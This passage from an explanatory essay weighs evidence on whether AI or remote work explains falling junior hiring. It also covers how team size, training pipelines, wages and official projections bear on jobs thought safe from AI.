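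The link with tacit knowledge remained after the researchers accounted for how many workers in an occupation have degrees, but the link with codified knowledge did not. This supports the view that know-how is valuable for people who already have it. Beginners have little of it in any occupation and have to be hired before they can gain more. A model inferred the ratings from job descriptions, which is a poor substitute for measuring how much of the work has been recorded.

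### How solid the gap is

Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways besides their exposure to AI, such as employing more graduates and having more work that can be done at home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore adjusted for several of these differences. The table compares employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed groups, at firms that have been in the data since 2018.

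| Adjusted for | Growth in the most exposed group relative to the least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022, explain almost none of the gap. The slump in technology hiring also explains little, since leaving out computer occupations barely changed the result. Adjusting for education makes the biggest difference, and after all three adjustments the remaining gap is small enough to be due to chance.

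The right reading of the education result depends on why graduates' occupations declined. If the pandemic left young graduates less well prepared, the adjustment rightly removes the effect of a cause other than AI. But if AI is best at what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as the ends of a range.

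Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, but by November 2022 they were already back to about their 2018–2019 position relative to other occupations. They kept falling for more than three years afterwards, which suggests the later decline was more than a return to normal.

The timing of the decline in young workers' employment suggests that AI alone does not explain it. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared young workers in more and less exposed occupations within the same firm, so that the firm's general difficulties could not explain the difference. They found that the decline became statistically significant only in 2024. They think other factors explain at least some of the earlier fall.

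The payroll sample also leans towards large firms. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers in the most exposed group fell behind those in the least exposed by 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the government's American Community Survey. The gaps are similar in professional services, information and finance, at 23 and 21 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. The gap therefore looks real in white-collar industries, but the 19 per cent figure is a poor estimate for the whole economy.

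### No general loss of jobs

Total employment in the payroll sample grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed occupations. In *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*, Smith (2026) notes that the share of Americans of prime working age who have jobs is close to a record high. Software developers' share of American jobs is also near its peak, even though employment of young developers has fallen, because firms have kept or added older ones.

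Studies from other countries also find little effect on overall employment. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to Danish government records on pay and hours, so they could study actual use of AI instead of relying on exposure scores. Serôdio, in *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story*, reports that they found earnings in 11 exposed occupations stayed within 1 per cent of what they would otherwise have been, and hours did not change. But the data end two years after ChatGPT's release, before agents could carry out long projects. Serôdio also cites a survey of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, which found that AI's effect on their employment over three years was roughly zero.

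A bad job market for young people isn't necessarily caused by AI. In Britain, employment has grown faster in occupations exposed to AI than in others. Among 16- to 24-year-olds, employment fell most in transport, retail, hospitality and communications, which Serôdio says are the sectors with the lowest exposure scores. He blames higher minimum wages for young people and new employment rules, among other causes. Remote work can't explain those losses either, since jobs like waiting tables can't be done from home.

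In the United States, too, many young people work outside the occupations that economists argue about. Economists at the bank BNP Paribas, cited in Axios' *The career ladder's disappearing rung* (2026), point to retail, leisure and construction, where jobs depend more on economic growth than on AI.

Two studies of individual firms do find losses. Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger used American résumés and job advertisements to identify firms that were adopting AI. According to Serôdio, junior employment at those firms fell by 9 per cent within six quarters, while senior employment did not change. In Britain, Bouke Klein Teeselink estimated that the most exposed firms had cut total employment by 4.5 per cent 18 months after ChatGPT's release, mostly in well-paid occupations. Losses at some firms can coexist with stable national employment if other firms hire the people affected or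 the losses are still too small to show up in the totals.

### The case for blaming remote work

Cowen's column relies on Lambert and Schindler's *The Broken Ladder* (2026), which covers the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. The two economists assembled 243 million records of new hires, mostly from LinkedIn profiles, and 407 million online job advertisements. In all four countries, the share of new hires who are early in their careers has fallen by 8 to 11 percentage points since 2019.

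Lambert and Schindler use a method called *difference-in-differences*, which compares how much two groups changed over the same period. Suppose that between 2019 and 2025 the junior share of new hires fell from 50 to 48 per cent for carpenters and from 40 to 33 per cent for financial analysts. The share fell by 2 points for carpenters and 7 for analysts. The 5-point difference measures the effect of whatever affected analysts more, as long as the two shares would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

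This comparison can't separate the effect of AI from that of remote work, because analysts are more exposed than carpenters to both. Lambert and Schindler measure exposure to AI with Eloundou and colleagues' scores, and exposure to remote work by the share of an occupation's job advertisements in 2021 and 2022 that offered at least one day a week at home or a similar arrangement. Considered separately, the two seem to explain the decline equally well. In occupations two standard deviations more exposed to either one, the junior share fell by about 5 points more by 2025, and the share of advertisements asking for three years' experience or less fell by about 3 points more.

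The two 5-point estimates can't be added together, because they largely describe the same occupations. To separate them, Lambert and Schindler put both measures into one equation, which in effect compares occupations that are equally exposed to AI but differ in remote work, and occupations that are equal in remote work but differ in AI exposure. In their main comparison of occupations, this shrinks the estimated effect of remote work on hiring by about a sixth and that of AI by more than two-thirds, leaving an AI effect that can't be reliably distinguished from zero.

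Among firms with similar exposure to both AI and remote work, those that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later shifted about 1 percentage point more of their hiring and job advertising away from beginners. The researchers' results vary little when they leave out any one group of occupations. The main exception is hiring in Britain, where AI exposure also predicts a decline after they account for remote work.

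Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026) reach a similar conclusion from American unemployment data. *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* reports that unemployment among graduates under 29 rose from 3.1 per cent in 2017–2019 to 3.7 per cent in 2022–2025, while it fell slightly for older graduates. The rise came from occupations that people can do remotely, such as software engineering. In occupations less suited to remote work, such as mechanical engineering, young graduates' unemployment rose relative to older workers' in 2020 but soon returned to normal. In what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, the economists estimate that remote work explains 64 per cent of the increase, or roughly 0.4 of a percentage point. This estimate assumes that the difference between the two kinds of occupation is due to remote work and not to some other way in which they differ.

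Joshua Mask, an economist at Temple University, tried to use timing to separate the two explanations. Remote work spread in 2020, almost three years before chatbots did, so chatbots can't have caused a problem that appeared in between. Temple University (2026) summarises his results, which use government survey data from 2012 to mid-2026. New workers in occupations where remote work is common earned about 2 per cent less a year than new workers elsewhere, and Mask found no consistent earnings loss from AI exposure.

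Mask's study is better evidence of when the problem started than of what firms think of remote beginners. He suggests that some workers may accept a 2 per cent pay cut, or $1,000 on a $50,000 salary, because they save about that much on commuting. He also mentions higher interest rates and schooling lost during the pandemic as possible causes, and says he can't tell whether remote work alone is responsible.

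### Why firms might avoid remote beginners

A firm often hires a beginner for what they will be able to do in a few years. In a simplified version of Lambert and Schindler's model, a junior employee's value to the firm is

V = (n + λS) / (r + λ + q)

Here n is what the junior produces in a year, minus their pay and the cost of the time senior colleagues spend supervising them. S is the value of a senior employee to the firm, λ is the yearly rate at which juniors become seniors, r is the interest rate and q is the yearly rate at which juniors leave.

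Suppose n is $5,000, S is $100,000, λ is 0.25, r is 0.05 and q is 0.20. The junior is then worth $60,000 to the firm, mostly because they may become a senior worker. If remote work slows learning so that λ drops to 0.20, and extra supervision uses up the $5,000, the junior's value falls to about $44,000. In the model, firms hire juniors in proportion to this value, so they would hire about a quarter fewer, even if juniors were just as talented and AI had taken over none of their work.

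Remote work also makes it harder for managers to trust beginners. A manager knows from experience which senior employees are reliable, but has to judge a remote beginner's effort and habits from a distance. Cowen makes a similar argument, that managers trust the people they see. Firms that hire remotely also have less reason to train an analyst, because they can recruit an experienced one from another city. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming notes that more than 12 per cent of new hires now live over 50 miles from their workplace, whereas less than 4 per cent of workers did in 2019.

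A study by Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais of software engineers at a large American company supports the claim about learning. Engineers who sat near their teammates received 18 per cent more feedback on their code, and the youngest gained most. Senior engineers wrote more code when they worked from home, because they spent less time helping juniors. When the company's offices closed, it hired fewer inexperienced people. After the offices reopened, it hired more of them again, except for teams spread across several locations.

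That exception makes the general state of the economy an unlikely explanation for the company's choices. But this is only one company, and a reader of the article objected that software engineering, with its formal code reviews, may not be typical of finance, consulting or health care.

Studies comparing home and office work suggest that the effects depend on experience and on how much time people spend together. In a randomised trial at the Chinese travel company Trip.com, described by Serôdio, employees who worked partly from home were 33 per cent less likely to leave than those always in the office, and were more satisfied with their jobs. A study of 61,000 Microsoft employees found that they communicated less with people in other parts of the company after being sent home in 2020. Office work raised productivity among Indian data-entry workers and Turkish call-centre staff. Lambert and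 Schindler cite research at a fully remote firm, where meeting in person at the start made new employees more productive later and less likely to leave. Another study found benefits from just one office day a month.

These results are evidence against leaving beginners entirely on their own, but not against hybrid work in general. Fortune (2026) gives the example of a 22-year-old financial analyst who can't watch a senior colleague handle a difficult client call. A few well-chosen days together might be enough to fix that.

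### Two explanations for the same jobs

Lambert and Schindler report a correlation of 0.77 between an occupation's exposure to AI and its exposure to remote work. This is unsurprising, since an accountant who works on a screen, unlike a carpenter, can work from home and also leaves behind files that an AI system can read.

Because AI exposure and remote work are so highly correlated, the result depends heavily on the few kinds of occupation that are exposed to one and not the other. Lawyers, for example, can work remotely more easily than their AI scores suggest, while receptionists and bank tellers have high AI scores but usually have to be on site. Deming explains Lambert and Schindler's result by saying that junior hiring fell more in occupations like lawyers than in those like receptionists. Lawyers and receptionists also differ in many other ways, including how long they train and how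 much a beginner costs to employ.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could with the payroll data and got the opposite result. The table shows how much the junior share of new hires changed for each standard-deviation increase in exposure. Lambert and Schindler's figures compare 2023–2025 with earlier years, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues' figures compare 2025 with 2019.

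| Change in junior share | Lambert and Schindler, separately | Lambert and Schindler, together | Stanford, separately | Stanford, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote work | −1.69 points | −1.42 | −0.32 | +0.59 |
| AI | −1.34 points | −0.41 | −1.06 | −1.52 |

In the payroll data, AI exposure predicts a larger decline once the equation includes remote work, while remote work no longer predicts any decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the data. LinkedIn profiles overrepresent office workers, and the payroll sample overrepresents large firms that have stayed in business. The two teams also define "junior" differently, Lambert and Schindler by the seniority of the position and the person's work history, and the Stanford team by age. A 35-year-old who has just retrained as a programmer is junior in *The Broken Ladder* but not in the Stanford study.

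Neither dataset is clearly better. Payroll records show more reliably who got a job, while Lambert and Schindler's data cover more countries and come closer to measuring beginners' jobs. Because the same equation gives opposite results in these two large datasets, it is too early to say whether remote work or AI explains employment trends since 2022.

The AI scores are another reason for caution, since the 2023 ratings are a weak guide to where people use AI first. Lambert and Schindler ran a simulation that added random noise to the scores, to test whether such errors could make an AI effect look like a remote-work effect. Even with as much noise as signal, this happened less than 5 per cent of the time. But the errors may not be random. If AI is most useful where a firm's work is already digital, an occupation's suitability for remote work may indicate its real exposure to AI better than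 the AI score does, and some of AI's effect would appear in the equation as an effect of remote work.

Deming thinks remote work and AI affected employment in sequence. Remote work rose from 5 per cent of American workdays in 2019 to more than 60 per cent during the pandemic, and was still 25 per cent in May 2026. To work remotely, firms moved conversations and informal routines into support tickets, shared documents and chat messages, which AI could later use. Deming cites research by Gregor Schubert showing that firms that adopted remote work were more likely to invest in AI afterwards. This complicates even the studies that identify which firms adopted AI, because many of those firms had already made it harder to train juniors by going remote.

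The timing supports a sequence in which remote work reduced junior employment first and AI did so later. By Deming's reading, the junior share had already fallen by about 5 points when ChatGPT appeared, around half of the total decline, so chatbots can't have caused the early part of the fall. Only 5.4 per cent of American firms had adopted AI by early 2024. But remote work has been fairly stable recently, while the gap in the Stanford data has kept widening.

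That widening is weaker evidence for AI than it appears. If firms cut junior hiring once and kept it at the lower level, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds they employ would keep falling for about four years, until everyone hired under the old policy had turned 26. The share of new hires avoids this problem because it counts only people who have just started. In the Stanford analysis of AI exposure alone, the effect on that share grew from −0.81 points in 2024 to −1.06 in 2025. The increase is small compared with the uncertainty in both estimates, but it is in the direction we would expect if AI had begun to matter more.

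The two causes can also reinforce each other. In the earlier example, remote work reduced a junior's value to the firm from $60,000 to about $44,000. If AI also takes over tasks that used to earn the firm $5,000 a year from each junior, that value falls to about $33,000. Garicano and Luis Rayo make a similar argument in a model of apprenticeship, where beginners do routine work in exchange for training. When AI does that work, beginners have less to offer. But Deming doubts that AI will remain able to replace juniors but not their managers. If it keeps improving, he expects the pressure to reach more senior workers.

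### What this means for working from home

If remote work caused most of the decline in junior hiring, Cowen is right that being present helps a career, but the reason would be that beginners learn faster and earn trust more easily in person. It wouldn't follow that presence protects them from AI. Going to the office every day may make an analyst better at the job, but the firm can still automate the analysis.

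If AI caused the decline, working in the office would do even less to reverse it. An employer that no longer needs people to write first drafts won't hire juniors to write them just because they come to the office. Working in person could still help indirectly, if better training prepares juniors sooner for work that AI can't do. Deming's account also allows for a more direct benefit, because models can't learn from conversations that nobody records, but this advantage is small at a firm whose documents, messages and meetings are already on its computers.

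Cowen's advice also needs to be more specific about who else is in the office. Deming reports that working in a different building from one's teammates reduced feedback as much as working over video did. A beginner may gain little from commuting to an office to spend the day on calls with colleagues in other cities. Asking where the team sits and how often senior people are there is probably more useful than resolving to come in five days a week. The advice matters much less for established workers, which is consistent with Cowen exempting himself.

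None of these studies tests the advice directly. Lambert and Schindler compare occupations, regions and firms, and their results are about whom employers hire. They don't show whether a young employee who comes in every day keeps a job longer than a colleague at the same firm who works from home.

The evidence also does little to show whether in-person occupations resist AI for the reasons Cowen gives. Carpenters and home health aides have low exposure to language models and remote work, so their employment could have held up equally well under either explanation.

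## How many people the protected jobs employ, and at what pay

A job can resist AI while many of the people who do it lose work or pay. Employers may need fewer of them for the same amount of work, and people who lose other jobs may compete for the remaining positions. Elder care, carpentry and management could all survive but offer too few jobs, or too little pay, to make up for what workers lose elsewhere.

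### How small a team can get

Cowen thinks consulting firms could provide the human contact clients pay for while employing about a third of their current staff. Jason Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, makes a similar estimate for the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which he chaired from mid-2013 to the start of 2017. The council has about 35 staff, including roughly ten senior economists and ten junior researchers. Furman thinks about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council did under him.

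Furman bases this partly on his first job there, as a junior staff member in the Clinton administration. He tracked economic data, wrote short memos, and helped with forecasts and speeches. He thinks AI could do 95 per cent of that job under the direction of senior people. The other 5 per cent was looking after the chairman on trips, which once meant finding him a new tie. When Furman became chair, he mostly attended meetings, briefed the president, testified to Congress and gave speeches, and he thinks AI can't do any of these.

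Seniority alone doesn't explain the difference. Furman also worked at the National Economic Council, which employs similar people but runs the process of making policy. He thinks most of its junior staff are probably safer than some much more senior economists at the Council of Economic Advisers, because the junior staff spend their time running meetings and building coalitions. This fits Garicano's theory well, but it is one person's judgement, and nobody has tried running the Council of Economic Advisers with ten people.

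Furman's estimate is about repeating the council's past work, and he treats what the council should do in future as a separate and more important question. As with the radiologists, all 35 would keep their jobs only if demand grew, in this case to about three and a half times its old level, but a president has no more time for briefings than before.

Demand sometimes grows enough to offset the jobs that automation removes. *How not to lose your job to AI*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of cash machines, which reduced the number of tellers in a typical American bank branch from 21 to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened many more. They needed about 62 per cent more branches to employ as many tellers as before, and they opened more than that, so the number of tellers rose for two decades. It peaked in 2008 and then fell, probably because online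 banking replaced visits to the branch.

Consulting could follow a similar path. Cowen said on EconTalk that he expects a short boom, because companies will pay for advice on how to use AI, and then lower demand in the medium term. Being busy in 2026 therefore doesn't mean a consultant's job is safe.

### Where the next experts would train

Furman writes that he would not be who he is without the intense work and mentorship of his first job. If the council's ten junior researchers each stay for two years, it trains 50 people in a decade, whereas a ten-person council with two junior posts would train only ten.

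The loss might hardly affect the council, since most of its staff are temporary and take their skills elsewhere. It would instead hurt the universities, banks and government departments that hire them later. Many private employers similarly save money by hiring fewer beginners and hope to recruit experienced people whom others have trained.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) suggests that the problem could be worst among the best experts. In its model, an expert gives routine tasks either to novices or to machines. Novices can compete by accepting lower wages, but wages can't fall below zero, and a machine's higher productivity is worth more to a more skilled expert. Experts above a certain skill level therefore use only machines. If beginners learn by working alongside experts, this would keep them from learning from the best ones.

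Autor and Thompson (2026) are more optimistic in *Beyond Job Displacement*. They point out that firms cannot all rely on experience gained at other firms, so the shortage of experts would eventually make training worth paying for. They expect other fields to develop something like medical residencies, legal clerkships and flight simulators for pilots. But they note that some of these arrangements are unpaid and others charge the trainee. A graduate who would once have earned a salary while learning might have to pay for the same experience, which would favour people with savings or rich parents.

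### When displaced workers compete for the same jobs

People in a protected job can lose pay even if AI does none of their work. Suppose 100,000 people do the job at $50,000 a year, and every 1 per cent cut in pay leads employers to hire 0.5 per cent more people. If another 10,000 people need work there, pay has to fall by about 20 per cent, to $40,000, for employers to hire them all. Employers would then have 10 per cent more workers but spend 12 per cent less on pay in total. (Pay falls by about 17 per cent instead if each cut applies to the wage left by the last one.)

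The result depends heavily on how employers respond and on what happens to demand.

| Hiring response to a 1% pay cut | Growth in demand at the old wage | Pay cut needed to absorb 10% more workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | None | About 20% |
| 0.5% | 5% | About 10% |
| 0.5% | 10% | None |
| 2% | None | About 5% |

A licence or a long training period can protect pay by keeping newcomers out, but it also keeps out people AI has displaced. Nursing jobs would be little help to a 50-year-old bookkeeper who can't afford to retrain. Talent limits entry too. 80,000 Hours notes that "not everyone can be an artist" when it discusses the demand for human-made art.

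Competition can also spread down the pay scale. Cowen's consulting partner, who moves to Houston and whose pay falls from $1.4 million to $300,000, would still earn more than four times the average American wage. The partner may take a job that would have gone to a manager already working in energy, who then has to look for a lower-paid one. Cowen's worry about the partners is mainly political, because they are influential and will hate the change, and he doesn't know what they will vote for.

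### Which part of the job the machine takes

Competition for a job also depends on how much expertise it still requires after automation. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Both did a lot of routine recording, checking and calculating that software took over. Pay then rose in one occupation and fell in the other, and so did the number of workers, as the table shows. The pay figures are hourly averages adjusted for inflation.

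| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 538,000 | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

For accounting clerks, the routine tasks were the easier part of the job. Once software did them, the clerks spent more time solving problems that required specialised knowledge. Fewer people could do that, so employment fell by 32 per cent and pay rose by 39 per cent. For inventory clerks, calculating prices and tracking stock had required the most expertise. The remaining work was mostly counting stock and filling shelves, which many more people could do. Employment rose by 175 per cent and pay fell by 13 per cent.

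Autor and Thompson find the same pattern across 303 American occupations. They compared official descriptions of each occupation's tasks in 1977 and 2018, then matched the differences to changes in pay and employment between 1980 and 2018. They measured expertise by looking for rare words that occur mostly in one subject, such as "elasticity" in economics. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by about 18 per cent. A rise of a tenth of a standard deviation went with about 5 per cent fewer jobs.

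These results explain why exposure to automation alone is a poor guide to pay, but they don't show that every accounting clerk gained. As with travel agents, average pay can rise because the worst-paid people left. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because each clerk can handle far more accounts, so employers need fewer of them. The theory also assumes that some tasks remain for people to do, so it didn't fit telephone operators, whose jobs nearly disappeared.

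Automation's effect on a job can also change direction over time. Inventory software and handheld scanners took over much of the thinking in warehouse work. Amazon now plans to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots, and Autor and Thompson expect the remaining jobs to become scarcer, more technical and better paid.

They apply the same reasoning to AI and programmers. Writing basic code is a minor task for a senior engineer, who gains time for design when AI does it. For a junior engineer, it is the most expert part of the job, so they predict lower pay for beginners. They also predict possibly more jobs, because people with less technical training could enter the field. So far the payroll data show fewer young developers and little change in relative base pay. Employers may be slow to cut starting salaries, or may not need a less skilled person to do work that AI can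 finish alone.

### Comparative advantage and the new work

Cowen's main answer to all these worries is comparative advantage. Suppose AI can use an hour of computing either to write 20 reports or to make four follow-up calls to patients in a drug trial. A person can write one report or make two calls in an hour. AI is better at both tasks, but its lead is much larger for reports.

Suppose a company has one hour of computing and one hour of a person's time, and needs to make two calls. If AI makes the calls, it has half an hour left to write ten reports, and the person writes one, for a total of 11. If the person makes the calls, AI can write 20 reports. The company therefore gets nine more reports by giving the calls to the person, even though AI would make them twice as fast.

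This works because computing is limited and has more valuable uses. Cowen expects new projects in fields such as energy, drug testing and care to create enough work for both computers and people. He told Sana that what we now call health care could grow to 30 or 40 per cent of the economy.

### What official projections show

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), published in August, cover 2025 to 2035. They support some of Cowen's list and give a rough idea of how many people those jobs employ. The table adds pay from two other bureau publications, *Annual mean wages for the largest occupations, May 2025* and *Fastest growing occupations*.

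| Occupation | Projected growth | Jobs gained or lost | Pay in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations | 3.5% | +5.9 million | $69,770 mean; $50,980 median |
| Home health and personal care aides | About 20% | +847,300 | $36,120 mean |
| Nurse practitioners | 41.0% | +137,800 | $132,300 median |
| Solar installers | 36.5% | +11,300 | $53,140 median |
| Office and administrative support | −4.0% | −752,100 | $46,420 mean for general office clerks |

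Energy employment is projected to grow fast, but from a small base. Utilities have the highest projected growth of any major sector, at 9.8 per cent, but would add only 58,800 jobs. The country would lose almost 13 office jobs for every job it gained in utilities. Solar installers and wind turbine technicians together would gain fewer than 15,000 jobs. These figures don't cover everyone Cowen has in mind, because construction, factories and oil companies also employ people to supply energy. The median solar installer earns slightly more than the median American worker, according to the bureau's *Solar Photovoltaic Installers*.

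The figures for science are harder to compare with Cowen's forecast that millions of people will run experiments. The bureau expects scientific occupations to grow by 7.5 per cent, about twice the average. It also expects professional, scientific and technical services to add 926,700 jobs, but that sector includes AI consultants and many others who don't run experiments. If Cowen is right, most of the millions he expects to run experiments are missing from these projections.

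Private health care and social assistance gain 2.2 million jobs, or 37 per cent of all new ones, mainly because the population is ageing and more people have chronic diseases. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) reports that home health and personal care aides alone gain 847,300. That is about one in seven of all new jobs. Aides are already the largest American occupation, with 4.3 million workers, according to the bureau's *Employment for the largest occupations, May 2025*.

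Aides earn about half the average wage, and many don't work full time. PHI (2025), an American organisation that studies care work, puts the median annual earnings of direct care workers at just under $26,000. It finds that 36 per cent of them live in households with incomes below twice the official poverty level. Growing demand could raise their pay, but governments fund much of this care and may not want to spend more.

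The number of new jobs for aides is close to the number of office jobs lost. If every displaced office clerk became an aide, total employment would stay about the same and no occupation's wage would have to fall, but the average clerk's pay would drop 22 per cent, from $46,420 to $36,120. Nurse practitioners earn much more, but the job requires a graduate degree and has far fewer openings.

The projections are less encouraging for government lawyers and live entertainment. Cowen expects government to need more lawyers to write laws for AI, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that legal occupations will grow by 2.9 per cent, less than average, and that federal employment will fall by 98,500. Imas's argument about human services includes live entertainment. The bureau projects that the arts, entertainment and recreation industry will gain 153,100 jobs, a rise of 5.7 per cent, but that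 the occupational group that includes artists, designers, performers and journalists will grow by only 1.5 per cent. It thinks generative AI may limit demand for some of these workers.

The bureau assumes full employment in 2035, so its projections are not evidence against mass unemployment. It also assumes that productivity and technology will advance at roughly their historical pace, and warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology moves much faster. The projections are most useful for comparing occupations in a future where AI is a fairly ordinary technology. The low pay of care work is more troubling because it appears in a scenario close to Cowen's own forecast of modest extra growth.

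### Work that doesn't pay enough to live on

The strongest objection to Cowen is that people could keep a comparative advantage in some work and still earn very little from it. In the drug trial example, the person's two calls save the company half an hour of computing. If computing costs $40 an hour, the company will pay the person up to $20 an hour to make the calls. If computing drops to $4 an hour, the company will pay no more than $2. The person is still relatively better at calls and can still find work, but would earn at most $4,000 for a year of 2,000 hours.

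Cheaper goods would help, as Cowen argues. If everything AI makes became 90 per cent cheaper, someone earning $4,000 a year could buy as much of it as $40,000 buys now. But AI can't make more land in places where people want to live. If rent stayed at $1,000 a month, it would come to $12,000 a year, three times that person's income.

Several prominent people think something like this could happen. Tawil (2026) calls them "the alarmed" in *The AI Labor Debate*, a review for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The economist Anton Korinek has said it is possible that "labor itself becomes optional for the economy" if developers succeed in building artificial general intelligence. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and he would bet against new jobs fully making up for the losses.

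Amodei argues that earlier machines improved over decades, affected particular industries and left people with clear roles, such as operating the machines. AI, he says, is improving within years, affects junior workers in many fields at once and keeps getting better at what it did badly. Workers would have less time to change jobs and fewer jobs to move to. The earlier machines still did lasting harm to some workers. After mechanised looms spread in the early nineteenth century, the wages and employment of hand-weavers fell sharply, and Autor and Thompson note that working-class living standards took five decades to start rising.

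Amodei and Cowen disagree mostly about speed, which matters because workers could suffer badly during a fast transition even if enough new jobs eventually appeared. Cowen differs more fundamentally from Korinek because Cowen assumes that production will continue to depend on some things only people can do or are allowed to do. When Hellermark suggested that he was assuming a permanent human bottleneck in every field, Cowen replied, "That's right." Korinek considers a world in which machines remove that bottleneck.

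If a machine can make the calls in the drug trial, the company won't pay a person more per call than a machine call costs. But if regulators insist on a human caller, cheaper computing no longer limits the caller's pay. It may even raise that pay, because AI would produce more drugs to test, and each trial would need calls that only people were allowed to make.

In a model by Epoch AI, described by 80,000 Hours, average wages first rise about tenfold under the default assumptions, because people do the remaining tasks that limit output. Wages then collapse in the late 2030s, when machines take over the last of those tasks. If people remain necessary for just 1 per cent of tasks, wages keep rising indefinitely. These results are not predictions, but they show that high pay today or in ten years can't settle whether Cowen or Korinek is right about the long run.

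Cowen's optimism depends heavily on which tasks are left to humans and who can do them. In the model, everyone's wages rise because everyone moves into the remaining 1 per cent of tasks. If robots learn the physical tasks on Cowen's list of human work, most of the remaining work will suit people with charm, connections or a professional licence. Their pay could rise enormously while everyone else competes with machines.

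To prepare for that possibility, Autor and Thompson propose giving everyone a share in productive assets from birth, so that people would receive part of the income from the machines that replaced them. They note that about 60 per cent of the value produced in industrial economies now goes to labour. Without a comparable source of income, people whose work had lost its value could not buy the cheap goods that Cowen expects AI to provide.
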